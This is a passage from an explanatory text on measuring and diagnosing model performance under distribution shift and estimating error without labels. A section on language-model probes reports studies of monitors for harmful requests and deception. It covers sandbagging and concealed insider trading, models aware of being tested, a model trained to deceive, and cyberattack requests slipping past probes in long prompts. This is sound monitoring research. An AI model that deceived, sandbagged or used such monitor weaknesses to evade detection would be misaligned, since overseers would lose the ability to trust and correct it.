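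Sanchez and colleagues' figure of one point comes from studies with only 16 to 188 test cases. The spreads in those studies probably include much of the finite-sample noise that Jordan's estimator would remove, so the calculation may count some of it twice. They acknowledge that they may overstate the problem for large test sets. In ordinary ImageNet training, the true standard deviation is 0.034 points, so a one-point difference on familiar images would be far larger than the seed could cause.

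### How precise is an average gap?

Suppose engineers train a new version of the parcel classifier with $S$ seeds and test every copy on the same $n$ cases in each of $E$ new simulators. They know the held-out error precisely, because the first simulator can supply as many cases as they need. The standard error of the average gap, meaning its standard deviation if they repeated the whole study, is then roughly

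$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{env}}^2}{E}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{S}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{case}}^2}{E\,n}}$$

Suppose the true gap has a standard deviation of 8 points across simulators and 2 points across seeds. For an error rate near 29%, $\sigma_{\text{case}}$ is about 45 points, because each answer is either right or wrong. With 5 simulators, 3 seeds and 1,000 cases in each simulator, the variance terms for simulators, seeds and cases are 12.8, 1.3 and 0.4. They sum to 14.5, so the standard error is $\sqrt{14.5}$, or 3.8 points.

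| Change to the study | Standard error |
|---|---|
| None | 3.8 points |
| 2,000 cases per simulator | 3.8 points |
| 6 seeds | 3.7 points |
| 10 simulators | 2.8 points |

Doubling the cases barely changes the standard error, since it halves a term that was already tiny. Only adding simulators helps much here. In general, the most useful addition depends on which term is largest. The five versions of the parcel classifier in the first section had error rates from 12% to 47%, with a standard deviation of 14 points. If results varied that much between seeds, the standard error would be 8.9 points. Doubling the seeds would reduce it to 6.8, while doubling the simulators would reduce it only to 8.5.

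The formula assumes that a good seed is equally good in every simulator, though Jordan's weak correlations suggest otherwise. If a seed's effect were independent across simulators, the seed term would shrink to 0.3 and the standard error to 3.7 points, so the assumption makes little difference here.

### The next environment

If the average gap in the five simulators is 25 points, the standard error of 3.8 gives a 95% range of roughly 14 to 36 points for the average over all such simulators. Someone about to use the classifier in a new place needs to know the gap in that place, which can lie much further from the average. The 95% range for one new simulator extends either side of the average by about

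$$2.78\times 8\times\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{5}}\approx 24\text{ points}$$

The 1 under the square root accounts for how far the new simulator may be from the average, and the 1/5 accounts for the uncertainty in an average of five. The multiplier is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because the engineers estimated the 8 points from only five simulators. Allowing for the seed and the finite test set adds about one point. The gap in the next simulator could therefore be anywhere from about zero to 50 points.

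Testing ten simulators would narrow this range to about 19 points either side. Testing an unlimited number would still leave it at about 16, because the simulators themselves differ.

The calculation assumes that gaps follow a bell curve and that the next environment comes from the same pool as the five tested. A simpler calculation needs only the second assumption. If all six environments are interchangeable, the new one has a one-in-six chance of being the worst. Neither calculation applies to a real street if the five simulators share a simplification that the street lacks.

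### A recipe or a single model

An average over seeds shows what engineers can expect if they train again with the same method. It is the right figure for comparing two training methods, or for planning around a classifier that engineers will retrain every month. But a user relies on one model, which may be much better or worse than the average. The three Greek models averaged 73.8, but none scored within two points of that average.

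A median can also mislead. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, trained networks to detect whether two shapes in an image are the same, then tested them on unfamiliar kinds of objects and reported medians over five seeds. In their most successful setup, most seeds gave nearly 100% accuracy on these objects, but one in five did substantially worse. The median accurately describes the typical run but doesn't show the bad one, so with this few seeds it is better to report every result.

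If the engineers have access to the user's environment, they can test the exact model they intend to release there. The seed then adds no uncertainty about that model's error in that environment, and 1,000 cases give an error rate accurate to within about 3 points. They can also train several copies and keep the best, since the copies' true error rates may differ there, as long as they measure the chosen copy's error on fresh cases. Retraining produces a different model, which needs its own test even if the recipe and data are the same.

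## Finding the cause of the drop

After confirming that a drop is real, engineers need to find its cause, because different causes need different repairs. If the new environment has more of the cases that the model already handled poorly, giving those cases more weight in training may be enough. If the right answers have changed, training on the old data may lead to wrong predictions, and the engineers will need new labels.

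### Splitting the drop in two

Suppose the engineers test another version of the parcel classifier separately on daytime runs, which are easy to judge, and on night-time runs, which are hard.

| | Share of runs, first simulator | Accuracy, first simulator | Share of runs, second simulator | Accuracy, second simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 90% | 98% | 50% | 98% |
| Night | 10% | 70% | 50% | 50% |
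| All runs | 100% | 95.2% | 100% | 74% |

Overall accuracy falls by 21.2 points. To see how much of this comes from the changed mix of runs, the engineers apply the old accuracies to the new mix, which gives half of 98% plus half of 70%, or 84%. The changed mix therefore accounts for 95.2 − 84 = 11.2 points. The other 10 points come from lower accuracy at night, which suggests that the relation between images and correct answers has changed. Perhaps the second simulator counts a night delivery only if the parcel is out of sight of the road.

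Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, give the general formula. Let $\ell_{\text{train}}(x)$ be the model's average loss on input $x$ in the training environment and $\ell_{\text{test}}(x)$ its average loss on the same input in the test environment. If $\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}$ and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}$ are averages over the inputs of the two environments, the generalisation gap is

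$$G(f)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[\ell_{\text{train}}(x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[\ell_{\text{train}}(x)\big]}_{\text{changed mix}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[\ell_{\text{test}}(x)-\ell_{\text{train}}(x)\big]}_{\text{changed relation}}$$

The result depends on the order of the steps. If the engineers change the accuracies first and the mix second, the changed relation explains only 2 points of the drop and the mix explains 19.2. Both calculations are correct. Accuracy at night falls by 20 points in either order, but that fall has a larger effect when half of all runs take place at night than when a tenth do. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses Shapley values, which average each cause's contribution over all possible orders. Here the averages are 15.2 points for the mix and 6 for the relation. Averaging is a fair way to divide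 the drop, but it is still a convention, so it helps to report each group's accuracy as well.

### Inputs that do not fall into groups

Photographs rarely come in neat groups, and the same photograph almost never appears in both environments. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, get around this by comparing the environments on a *shared distribution*, a mix of inputs that are reasonably common in both. If an input has frequency $p(x)$ in the training environment and $q(x)$ in the test environment, its share of the new mix is

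$$s(x)\propto\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

No real data set has this mix, so the engineers imitate it by reweighting the cases they have. Using equal numbers of cases from each environment, they train a classifier to tell which environment an input came from, as they would for a proxy A-distance. Let $\pi(x)$ be the classifier's probability that input $x$ came from the test environment. They weight each training-environment case in proportion to $\pi(x)$ and each test-environment case in proportion to $1-\pi(x)$. This gives more weight to cases that could have come from either environment than to cases of a kind found almost only in their own.

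For the parcel classifier, the shared mix is 79% day and 21% night. The engineers compute four accuracies and take the differences between them:

| Cases | Accuracy | Fall from the row above | What the fall measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| First simulator | 95.2% | | |
| First simulator, reweighted to the shared mix | 92.2% | 3.0 points | More of the hard cases that training already contained |
| Second simulator, reweighted to the shared mix | 88.1% | 4.1 points | Changed relation |
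| Second simulator | 74% | 14.1 points | Inputs that were rare or absent in training |

Cai and colleagues tested the method on models that predict from census data whether a person has a job. They created three shifts with known causes, and in each case the split led to a repair that worked.

| Shift | Harder familiar inputs | Changed relation | Rare or unseen inputs | Repair | Accuracy after repair |
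|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, education not recorded | 0.8 points | 6.3 points | 1.4 points | Record education | 61% → 70% |
| Ages up to 25 only, to the general population | 0.2 points | 0.0 points | 17.2 points | Collect data on all ages | 66% → 73% |
| Too many people up to 25, to the general population | 2.0 points | 0.3 points | 5.2 points | Reweight the existing data | 69% → 80% |

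As the Maryland example shows, a "changed relation" can result from a difference in a variable that nobody recorded. People in Maryland tend to have more education than people in West Virginia, and education affects employment. Because the records omit education, two people with identical records can have different chances of having a job in the two states. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) argues that missing variables make changed relations common in tabular data, whereas changed inputs are more common in images.

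The method needs overlap between the environments. In the second census example, no one in the training data was older than 25, so the method attributes errors on older people to "rare or unseen inputs", whatever the actual cause. If the environments share no inputs, the split is invalid, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge. This rules out the method for the hot-rolling surrogates, whose training and test ranges did not overlap in the most important setting.

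The split can also explain why an attempted repair failed. Cai and colleagues examined a network for satellite images trained with domain-adversarial training, an adaptation method that makes the internal representations of old and new images hard to tell apart. With ordinary training, changed representations accounted for 7.4 points of the drop, and a changed relation between representations and answers accounted for none. With adaptation, the figures were 1.7 and 5.3 points, and the network was no more accurate on the new images. The adaptation had probably given similar representations to images with different right answers.

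### What a split can miss

Recorded inputs may change because the world has changed or because the recording has gone wrong. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts which users of a music service will cancel their subscriptions. If users listen less, their recorded activity falls and more of them cancel. Recorded activity also falls if the software fails to match some users to their listening records and fills in zeros, but nobody has become more likely to cancel. A real drop in listening may call for retraining the model, while missing records call for repairing the software.

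Assuming the wrong cause can be worse than assuming that nothing has changed. Leest and colleagues tried a method that attributes every shift to a changed population. When the population had changed, the method's estimate of the model's F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, was off by 0.01 on average. When the records were faulty instead, it was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming no change. No one could have told from the data alone which case applied, so engineers also need to monitor the software that produces the inputs. For example, the parcel classifier's images might be darker because of more night runs or a dirty lens.

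Average performance can also fall only slightly when a small group suffers a large loss. Singh and colleagues give the example of a hospital readmission model that is 85% accurate in one hospital and 83% in another. The two-point fall could come from a much larger fall for patients with one disease. Their method first tests whether any sufficiently large group suffers an unacceptable loss from a changed mix or a changed relation. It then tests whether changes in a few variables explain that loss.

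### Extrapolation and shortcuts

Once engineers know which cases account for the drop, they still have to find out why the model gets them wrong. Sometimes the model has to extrapolate, as Beucler and colleagues' climate network did when warm air held more water vapour than any air in its training data. Engineers can check for this by comparing errors on test cases inside and outside the training range, or by using a graded series to see whether errors start to rise at the edge of that range. Even when each input is within range, the combination may be new to the model.

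A model can also fail on familiar-looking inputs if it relied on a cue that tracked the right answer only in training, like the open door in the parcel example. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) study why models learn such shortcuts when they don't need them. In their example, a classifier has to tell cows from camels, and most of the training cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand. The classifier could ignore the background, because shape alone identifies every animal. The researchers found two reasons why linear classifiers, which add up weighted inputs and choose a class by the sign of the total, still give the background some weight.

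*Geometric skew* concerns the solution that training approaches if it runs long enough. For linear classifiers, this is the solution with the smallest weights that gives every training case a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Separating many animals by shape takes larger weights than separating a few, probably because a larger collection contains more unusual animals. The solution with the smallest weights therefore uses the background for most animals, and small shape weights for the few cows on sand and camels on grass.

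Let $r$ be the size of the shape weights needed for this minority alone, divided by the size needed for all the animals. If the background counts as +1 or −1, its weight $w$ satisfies

$$1-2\sqrt{r}\;\le\; w\;\le\;\frac{1}{r}-1$$

If $r$ is 0.04, the background's weight is at least 0.6. Moving a cow from grass to sand then lowers its score by at least 1.2, so a cow that scored just 1 on grass is classified as a camel on sand. If $r$ is 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11 and the background hardly matters.

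*Statistical skew* arises because training stops before it reaches that solution. At first, every case affects the weights about equally. If the background matches the animal in 90% of cases, those cases outweigh the rest and the background's weight grows. The updates shrink as the classifier improves, so later training removes this weight extremely slowly. Even when the final solution would ignore the background, the background's influence relative to shape falls only in proportion to $1/\ln t$ over training time $t$. Halving the influence that remains at $t$ = 1,000 requires training until $t$ = 1,000,000.

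To isolate the statistical effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues started with equal numbers of majority and minority images, then copied the majority images until they outnumbered the minority images ten to one. The copies added no new shapes, but the networks still relied more on the cue. By the same reasoning, repeating minority cases can correct a statistical skew but not a geometric one.

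Their proofs cover only linear classifiers on tasks where the reliable feature is always sufficient. If some animals are hard to identify by shape, even the classifier that is most accurate in the training environment will use the background, much as the skin-lesion classifier used ink marks.

### Changing one cue at a time

The most direct test for a shortcut is to change the suspected cue and leave everything else alone. In a simulator, the engineers can render each final image of a run with the door open and with it closed, and with and without the parcel. Suppose the classifier reports a delivery in these shares of images:

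| | Door open | Door closed |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel on the step | 97% | 60% |
| No parcel | 55% | 4% |

Opening the door raises the share of cases reported as deliveries by 37 points when there is a parcel and by 51 when there is none. If the classifier ignored the door, the two columns would match. With equal numbers of successes and failures, the error rate would be 3.5% if the door opened after every delivery and at no other time, because only the 97% and 4% cells would occur. It would be 25.5% if the door opened at random half the time.

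*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) uses the same design to study whether a language model's internal state shows that it is being tested. Earlier work compared benchmark questions with ordinary chat, so format and purpose changed together. This paper adds test questions in a casual format and ordinary requests in a benchmark format.

Accuracy can drop after such an edit even if the cue never tracked the answer in training. Nagarajan and colleagues added a line to every training image, regardless of class, and then made the line brighter in the test images. The network's accuracy fell by at least 27%. Engineers should also try an equally large edit to something irrelevant, such as the colour of the letterbox. If accuracy drops as much as it did after the door was edited, the classifier may just be sensitive to edits in general.

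### Probes for harmful requests and true statements

A *probe* is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations as input. Activations are the numbers the model computes while processing text. Developers use probes to detect things such as harmful requests or deceptive answers. Probes take little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway. Researchers can test probes by rewriting the text.

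In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on unseen requests from the collections used in training. On two other collections of harmful requests, they detected between 0% and 43%.

To find out why, the researchers had a language model replace the harmful content of some requests but keep the grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these requests as harmless. When the model reworded some of the harmless versions, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. The probes had evidently learned how harmful requests were phrased. They also responded to alarming words, flagging 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process.

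The rewording changed several features at once, so we can't tell which aspect of style mattered. But the training data clearly contained shortcuts, because a classifier that only counted words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on the same collections. Engineers can run this kind of baseline before testing in a new environment. If word counts do almost as well as the probe, high held-out accuracy is little evidence that the probe detects harm.

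Even a one-word edit can change more than the researcher intends. Inserting "not" into a sentence to test a probe that detects true statements also shifts the positions of later words and makes the sentence negative, which language models represent separately from whether it is true. For these reasons, *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) instead compares pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet".

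The effect of negation also depends on which layer of the language model the probe reads. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that at layer 7, a pattern that reverses for negated sentences explained about 38% of the truth-related variation in activations, while a general pattern that works for sentences with and without negation explained about 10%. By the middle layers, the general pattern was stronger. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) hypothesises that success with negated sentences depends more on the language model than on the type of probe.

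### Probes for deception

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained five kinds of deception probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. Each training pair contained the same unfinished true statement, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. The probes used only the activations from the statement. On held-out pairs, three of the five probes had a perfect AUROC of 1.000.

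The probes' best AUROC was 0.992 on one new data set, AI Liar, but only 0.706 on another, Roleplaying. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the scores differ because the two data sets differ in what makes an example deceptive. In AI Liar, as in training, the honest and deceptive examples contain identical answers, and only the situation described beforehand differs. In Roleplaying, the situation is the same and the answers differ. A probe that had learned to detect situations calling for deception would do well on AI Liar and poorly on Roleplaying.

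This explanation fits the scores, but the two data sets differ in other ways, and AI Liar has only 54 examples. The language model may also matter, since a similar probe on a model with 70 billion parameters instead of 8 billion scored 0.964 on Roleplaying. Varying the situation and the answer independently within one set of scenarios would test the explanation better.

A low score could also mean that the activations contain little information about deception in the new setting. Yoo and Skapars (2026) checked this in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* by training reference probes on each test set. They used the same language model, with Roleplaying as the training environment. The test sets involved sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming, and concealing insider trading.

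| Test set | AUROC, trained on Roleplaying | AUROC, trained on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading, confirmation | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The activations contained the information, but the probes trained on Roleplaying gave weight to the wrong features. Yoo and Skapars nearly closed the gap by restricting those probes to between 8 and 15 components of the activations. They chose these components using labelled test cases, so this result is an upper limit on what selection can achieve. A language model that chose components from written descriptions, without test labels, closed 78% of the gap to that limit on the insider-trading reports and 25% on sandbagging.

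### When two labels agree on every training case

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which ordinary validation cannot reveal what a probe has learned. A prompt gives a language model a secret value, 0 or 1, and prescribes its answer, which is the true value for an ally and the opposite for a rival. With allies, the true value and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on allies could be detecting either. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. With rivals, the two are opposites, so a probe that scores an AUROC of $a$ for the truth must score $1-a$ for the prescribed answer.

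Jayabahu compared two ways of testing such probes on 14 versions of the prompt. A *refitted* probe was trained anew on ally conversations for each version, while a *frozen* probe was trained on one reference prompt and used unchanged on every version. With rivals, the refitted probes' AUROC for the truth ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, and the frozen probe's from 0.875 to 1.000. On the version where the refitted probe scored 0.080, the frozen probe scored 0.986 on the same conversations, although both were 100% accurate on held-out ally conversations.

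The truth was still readable with the frozen probe under this prompt, though a researcher who used only refitted probes might conclude that the model had hidden or lost it. Frozen probes can also fail. When the model had to work out the value instead of reading it in the prompt, some probes trained on the original task and then frozen fell to 0.282, while probes trained on the new task reached 1.000. Reporting results for both frozen and refitted probes helps separate a change in the probe from a change in the activations.

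The remedy is to include training cases where the possible labels disagree. For a model that had learned through rewards to deceive every rival, a probe trained only on allies scored 0.006, and one trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, which may explain some of the improvement. The prompt also stated the secret value, so the probe may have read a retained copy of it. Outside such a game, developers may have no labelled examples of deception to add.

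### Probes on long prompts

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect when users asked Gemini, Google's language model, for help with cyberattacks. Some prompts were short, with fewer than 10,000 tokens (pieces of words). The long ones also contained large amounts of computer code.

| How the probe combines its scores for individual tokens | Attacks missed, short prompts | Attacks missed, long prompts |
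|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Average with learned weights ("attention") | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| The same, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% |
| Highest weighted average over any 10 tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% |

Dilution can explain why the plain average fails. If 1,000 tokens of a request each score 9 and 900,000 tokens of code each score 0, the average is about 0.01. Taking the highest score avoids dilution but can cause false positives, because a longer prompt has more chances to include a harmless passage that scores highly. One probe of this type caught every attack in long prompts but also flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts.

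The attention probe trained on long prompts shows that the activations contained enough information to detect these attacks, although this training cost 22 times as much. The long prompts differed from the short ones in their requests as well as their length. Kramár and colleagues also set the alarm thresholds on short prompts, so threshold drift may account for some of the misses. Testing the same requests at several lengths and computing AUROC at each length would separate these explanations.

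## Estimating the gap when the test environment has no labels

Engineers often have plenty of cases from a new environment but no labels to show which predictions were right. Several methods estimate the error rate from unlabelled cases, and each assumes something about how the new environment differs from the training environment.

### Why every method needs an assumption

Suppose two simulators produce the same images, but every run that counts as a delivery in one counts as a failure in the other. A classifier that errs on 29% of cases in one simulator errs on 71% in the other. Any estimate of the error rate computed from the images and the classifier's outputs will be the same for both, so it must be wrong by at least 21 points for one of them.

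*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that nobody can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in the test environment unless the known data and the assumptions about the shift together fix the probability of each label for each input.

The problem also arises with ordinary shifts. Suppose half of all runs in the first simulator succeed. The parcel is visible in 80% of the successes and in none of the failures, and a simple classifier reports a delivery whenever it sees a parcel. It errs on 10% of runs, all of them successes with a hidden parcel. In a new simulator, the share of images with a visible parcel falls from 40% to 8%. There are two natural explanations:

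- Under label shift, the robot succeeds in only 10% of runs and the parcel is still visible in 80% of those. The classifier errs on 2% of runs.
- Under covariate shift, an image without a parcel still has the one-in-six chance of showing a success that it had before. The classifier errs on 15% of runs.

The unlabelled images are the same in both cases, so the engineers need some other reason to prefer one explanation.

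### Reweighting labelled cases

*Importance weighting* assumes covariate shift. Engineers take labelled held-out cases from the training environment and give more weight to those that are more common in the test environment:

$$\hat R_{\text{test}}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i),\qquad w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

If an input is three times as common in the test environment as in training, its loss counts three times. The classifier used to compute the proxy A-distance can also provide the weights. If it assigns an input a probability $\pi$ of coming from the test environment, the input's weight is $\pi/(1-\pi)$. Under label shift, the weight depends on the label $y$ instead and equals $p_{\text{test}}(y)/p_{\text{train}}(y)$.

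Like Cai and colleagues' split, the method needs the environments to overlap, and it becomes unreliable when some kinds of test input are rare in the training environment. Suppose fog appears in 0.1% of runs in the first simulator and 30% in the second. A sample of 1,000 held-out cases might contain one foggy image, with a weight of 300, and 999 clear images with weights of about 0.7. If the classifier errs on 4% of the clear images, they add 2.8 points to the estimate. The single foggy image adds 30 points if the classifier gets it wrong and none otherwise.

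The estimate is therefore either 2.8% or 32.8%. If the classifier errs on half of all foggy images, the true error is 17.8%, so both estimates are 15 points off. A common formula for the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, gives about 11 for these 1,000 cases. A sample of this size also has a 37% chance of containing no foggy images.

A coarser version groups cases by the classifier's confidence instead of by input. It measures the error rate in each confidence band on held-out cases, then averages these rates, weighting each by its band's share of the test cases. This avoids very large weights for unusual images, but it assumes that a given level of confidence corresponds to the same error rate in both environments.

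### Using the classifier's confidence

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the classifier's average confidence on the new cases. This estimate is correct if the classifier is well calibrated on those cases, but classifiers often become overconfident in new environments. The *difference of confidences* method takes the classifier's accuracy on held-out cases from the training environment and subtracts the fall in average confidence between those cases and the new ones.

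Garg and colleagues proposed *average thresholded confidence*, or ATC, which counts the cases below a confidence threshold. Suppose the engineers have ten cases from each environment:

| Cases | Confidence, from highest to lowest |
|---|---|
| Held-out, two of them wrong | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.88, 0.80, 0.72, 0.60 |
| Test environment, unlabelled | 0.97, 0.95, 0.91, 0.86, 0.79, 0.74, 0.70, 0.66, 0.61, 0.55 |

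1. The classifier is wrong on two of the ten held-out cases, an error of 20%.
2. The engineers choose a threshold $t$ that puts 20% of the held-out cases below it. Here 0.75 works. It doesn't matter which two cases were wrong.
3. They count the test cases below 0.75. There are five, so the estimated error is 50%.

If $c(x)$ is the confidence on input $x$, and $x'_1,\dots,x'_m$ are the test cases, the estimate is

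$$\hat R_{\text{test}}(f)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}\big[c(x'_j)<t\big]$$

The other two methods give much lower estimates from the same numbers. Average confidence on the test cases is 0.774, which implies an error of 23%. Average confidence on the held-out cases was 0.872, so difference of confidences adds the 9.8-point drop to the held-out error of 20%, giving about 30%.

ATC's estimate is exact when the number of wrong answers above the threshold equals the number of right answers below it. ATC chooses the threshold so that these numbers are equal on the held-out cases, and assumes that they stay equal in the test environment. ATC fails if the classifier makes many confident mistakes there, for example because it still treats an open door as evidence of a delivery. In tests on image and language data, Garg and colleagues found ATC's estimates two to four times as accurate as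 those of earlier methods.

ATC did much worse in a test on radar. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, used recordings of ships and buoys made over three days as the sea changed. They trained eight detectors, each on one recording, and tested each on the other 70. ATC's estimates of the error rate were off by 27 percentage points on average. Average confidence, difference of confidences and the banded version of importance weighting were off by 31 to 32 points. These averages give equal weight to each range of true error rates, so severe failures count as much as mild ones. The detectors often remained confident when they were wrong, so the estimated error rates were far too low in the worst conditions.

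Zang and colleagues got much better results by also using the proportions of the classes. Suppose half of the runs in the first simulator succeed, and the parcel classifier reports success in only 20% of runs in the second. If half of the runs there still succeed, at least 30% of its verdicts must be wrong, however confident it is. Their method builds on this idea with *optimal transport*, which matches two distributions so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. It matches the classifier's outputs to labels in the training proportions and uses the average mismatch as the estimated error. This estimate was off by 3.8 points on average, and a version with a threshold like ATC's was off by 2.2.

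These methods assume that the class proportions do not change. That may be reasonable for one stretch of sea, but it is a poor assumption for a classifier that grades robots, because those proportions depend on the robot's success rate, which the engineers are trying to measure.

### Agreement between separately trained models

Engineers can also train a second model with a different seed and count how often the two disagree on unlabelled cases. The disagreement rate equals the error rate if, for every $q$, among the images that a share $q$ of all possible training runs would label as deliveries, a share $q$ really show deliveries. Two randomly chosen runs disagree on such an image with probability $2q(1-q)$. A random run mislabels a failure as a delivery with probability $q(1-q)$ and a delivery as a failure with the same probability, so its total error is also $2q(1-q)$.

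The condition is therefore that the votes of many runs are well calibrated. This can fail if the runs share a mistake. If two classifiers disagree on a share $d$ of yes-or-no cases and are both wrong on a share $b$, their average error is $b+d/2$. Without labels, we can measure $d$ but not $b$. Two parcel classifiers that both rely on the open door might disagree on 4% of images and both be wrong on another 27%, for an average error of 29%. Zang and colleagues warn that such shared errors are likely when the models have the same design and training data.

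### A straight line across models

In the ImageNet re-collection, models' accuracies on the original and new test sets lay close to a straight line. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports strong correlations between accuracy inside and outside the training environment on other tasks too, including satellite and wildlife images. These correlations held across model designs, training settings, amounts of training data and training durations. They were weaker for some artificial corruptions and for tumour images from different hospitals.

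Engineers who know the line can estimate a new model's shifted accuracy from its held-out accuracy. But fitting the line requires labels to measure other models' accuracy in the test environment. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) estimates the line without labels by using agreement between pairs of neural networks. When accuracy follows a line, this agreement tends to follow a line with nearly the same slope and intercept.

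For example, suppose pairs of parcel classifiers that agree on 90% of images in the first simulator agree on 59% in the second, and pairs that agree on 95% in the first agree on 69% in the second. Each extra point of agreement in the first simulator corresponds to two extra points in the second. If accuracy follows the same line, a classifier with 96% accuracy in the first simulator will have 71% in the second. Engineers can check without labels whether agreement follows a line, but they have to assume that accuracy follows the same one. *Agreement-on-the-Line* reports the pattern for many networks and data sets but does not claim it is universal.

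The line can even slope downwards. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was a misleading cue to the right answer. They also corrupted many of the training labels. Among networks that had memorised every training label, those with higher held-out accuracy had lower accuracy on the shifted images. The relationship was positive with clean labels, despite the misleading cue, and weaker but still positive for networks that had not fully memorised the corrupted labels. The same reversal appeared on coloured digits at high levels of label noise.

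To memorise a wrong label, a model has to use features that have nothing to do with the task. These may do little harm until the environment changes. Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. Suppose a classifier uses $k$ irrelevant features with weights between $\tau$ and $M$ in size, and no case it classifies as positive scores above $C$. In the new environment, the features move against their weights by at least $\gamma$ on average, with independent random variation of size $\sigma$. If $C$ is at most $k\tau\gamma$, the probability that the shift turns a positive verdict negative is at least

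$$1-e^{-\Gamma},\qquad \Gamma=\frac{k\,(\tau\gamma-C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}$$

With $\tau=M=\gamma=1$, $\sigma=2$ and $C=10$, this is at least 46% for 20 irrelevant features and almost 100% for 100. More data can lower shifted accuracy because, at a fixed rate of label noise, a larger training set contains more wrong labels to memorise. In their linear experiments, shifted accuracy fell with more data while held-out accuracy rose.

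A benchmark can also show a strong linear fit because many of its models failed in the same way. In *Data Curation Matters*, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) studied 4,615 configurations of models that predict whether working adults in the United States earn more than $50,000. When they converted the records to text and trained on a language model's numerical representation of that text, many models gave the same answer for everyone. Such a model's accuracy in each place is the share of people for whom that answer is right, so the failed models cluster at one point when accuracy in one place is plotted against accuracy in another. The cluster can produce a strong fit that is little evidence of how well the working models transfer. Plotting the models and removing those that always give one answer would expose this problem.

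Even a real line may reflect an easy test. If doors in the second simulator still open after most deliveries, classifiers that rely on doors will do well in both simulators and fall on the line. The benchmark results would then not predict how well those classifiers do in a third simulator where doors open at random.

### An upper limit with an unknown term

A theorem published by Ben-David and colleagues in 2010 gives an upper limit on a classifier's error in a new environment:

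$$R_{\text{test}}(f)\le R_{\text{train}}(f)+\tfrac12\,d(P_{\text{train}},P_{\text{test}})+\lambda$$

$R_{\text{train}}(f)$ is the error in the training environment, which engineers can estimate from held-out cases.

The distance $d$ depends on the family of models. Two models in the family may disagree more often in one environment than in the other, and half of $d$ is the largest such difference in disagreement rate for any pair. If two possible parcel classifiers disagree on 10% of images in the first simulator and 60% in the second, half of $d$ is at least 50 percentage points. Estimating $d$ requires no labels, and the proxy A-distance is a practical stand-in for it.

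The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest total error that any single model in the family can achieve across the two environments:

$$\lambda=\min_{h}\big[R_{\text{train}}(h)+R_{\text{test}}(h)\big]$$

The proof compares $f$ with this best joint model, $h^*$. In the test environment, $f$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or the two disagree. Their disagreement rate there is at most their disagreement rate in the training environment plus half of $d$, and the training rate is at most the sum of their training errors. Combining these bounds gives the limit.

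Calculating $\lambda$ requires the right answers in the test environment. In the example of two simulators with identical images and opposite answers, $d$ is zero and a classifier with a 4% error in one has a 96% error in the other. Any model's errors in the two simulators add up to 100%, so $\lambda$ is 100% and the theorem gives an upper limit of 104%, which is correct but useless. An engineer who assumed that $\lambda$ was small would expect an error of about 4%.

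Making the internal representations of two environments more similar reduces $d$ but can increase $\lambda$, and that increase can explain why adaptation did not help the satellite network that Cai and colleagues examined.

The limit is also often far above the actual error. Miller and colleagues note that the correlations they found are more precise than this kind of theory would suggest.

### How the methods compare

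*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods on 29 data sets with 1,444 trained models. For each data set, it used rank correlation to measure how well each method ordered the models by accuracy, where 1 means a perfect order and −1 a completely reversed one. The table shows three of the better methods and how many of the ten scored above 0.7.

| Test data | ATC | Agreement | Optimal transport with a threshold | Methods above 0.7 |
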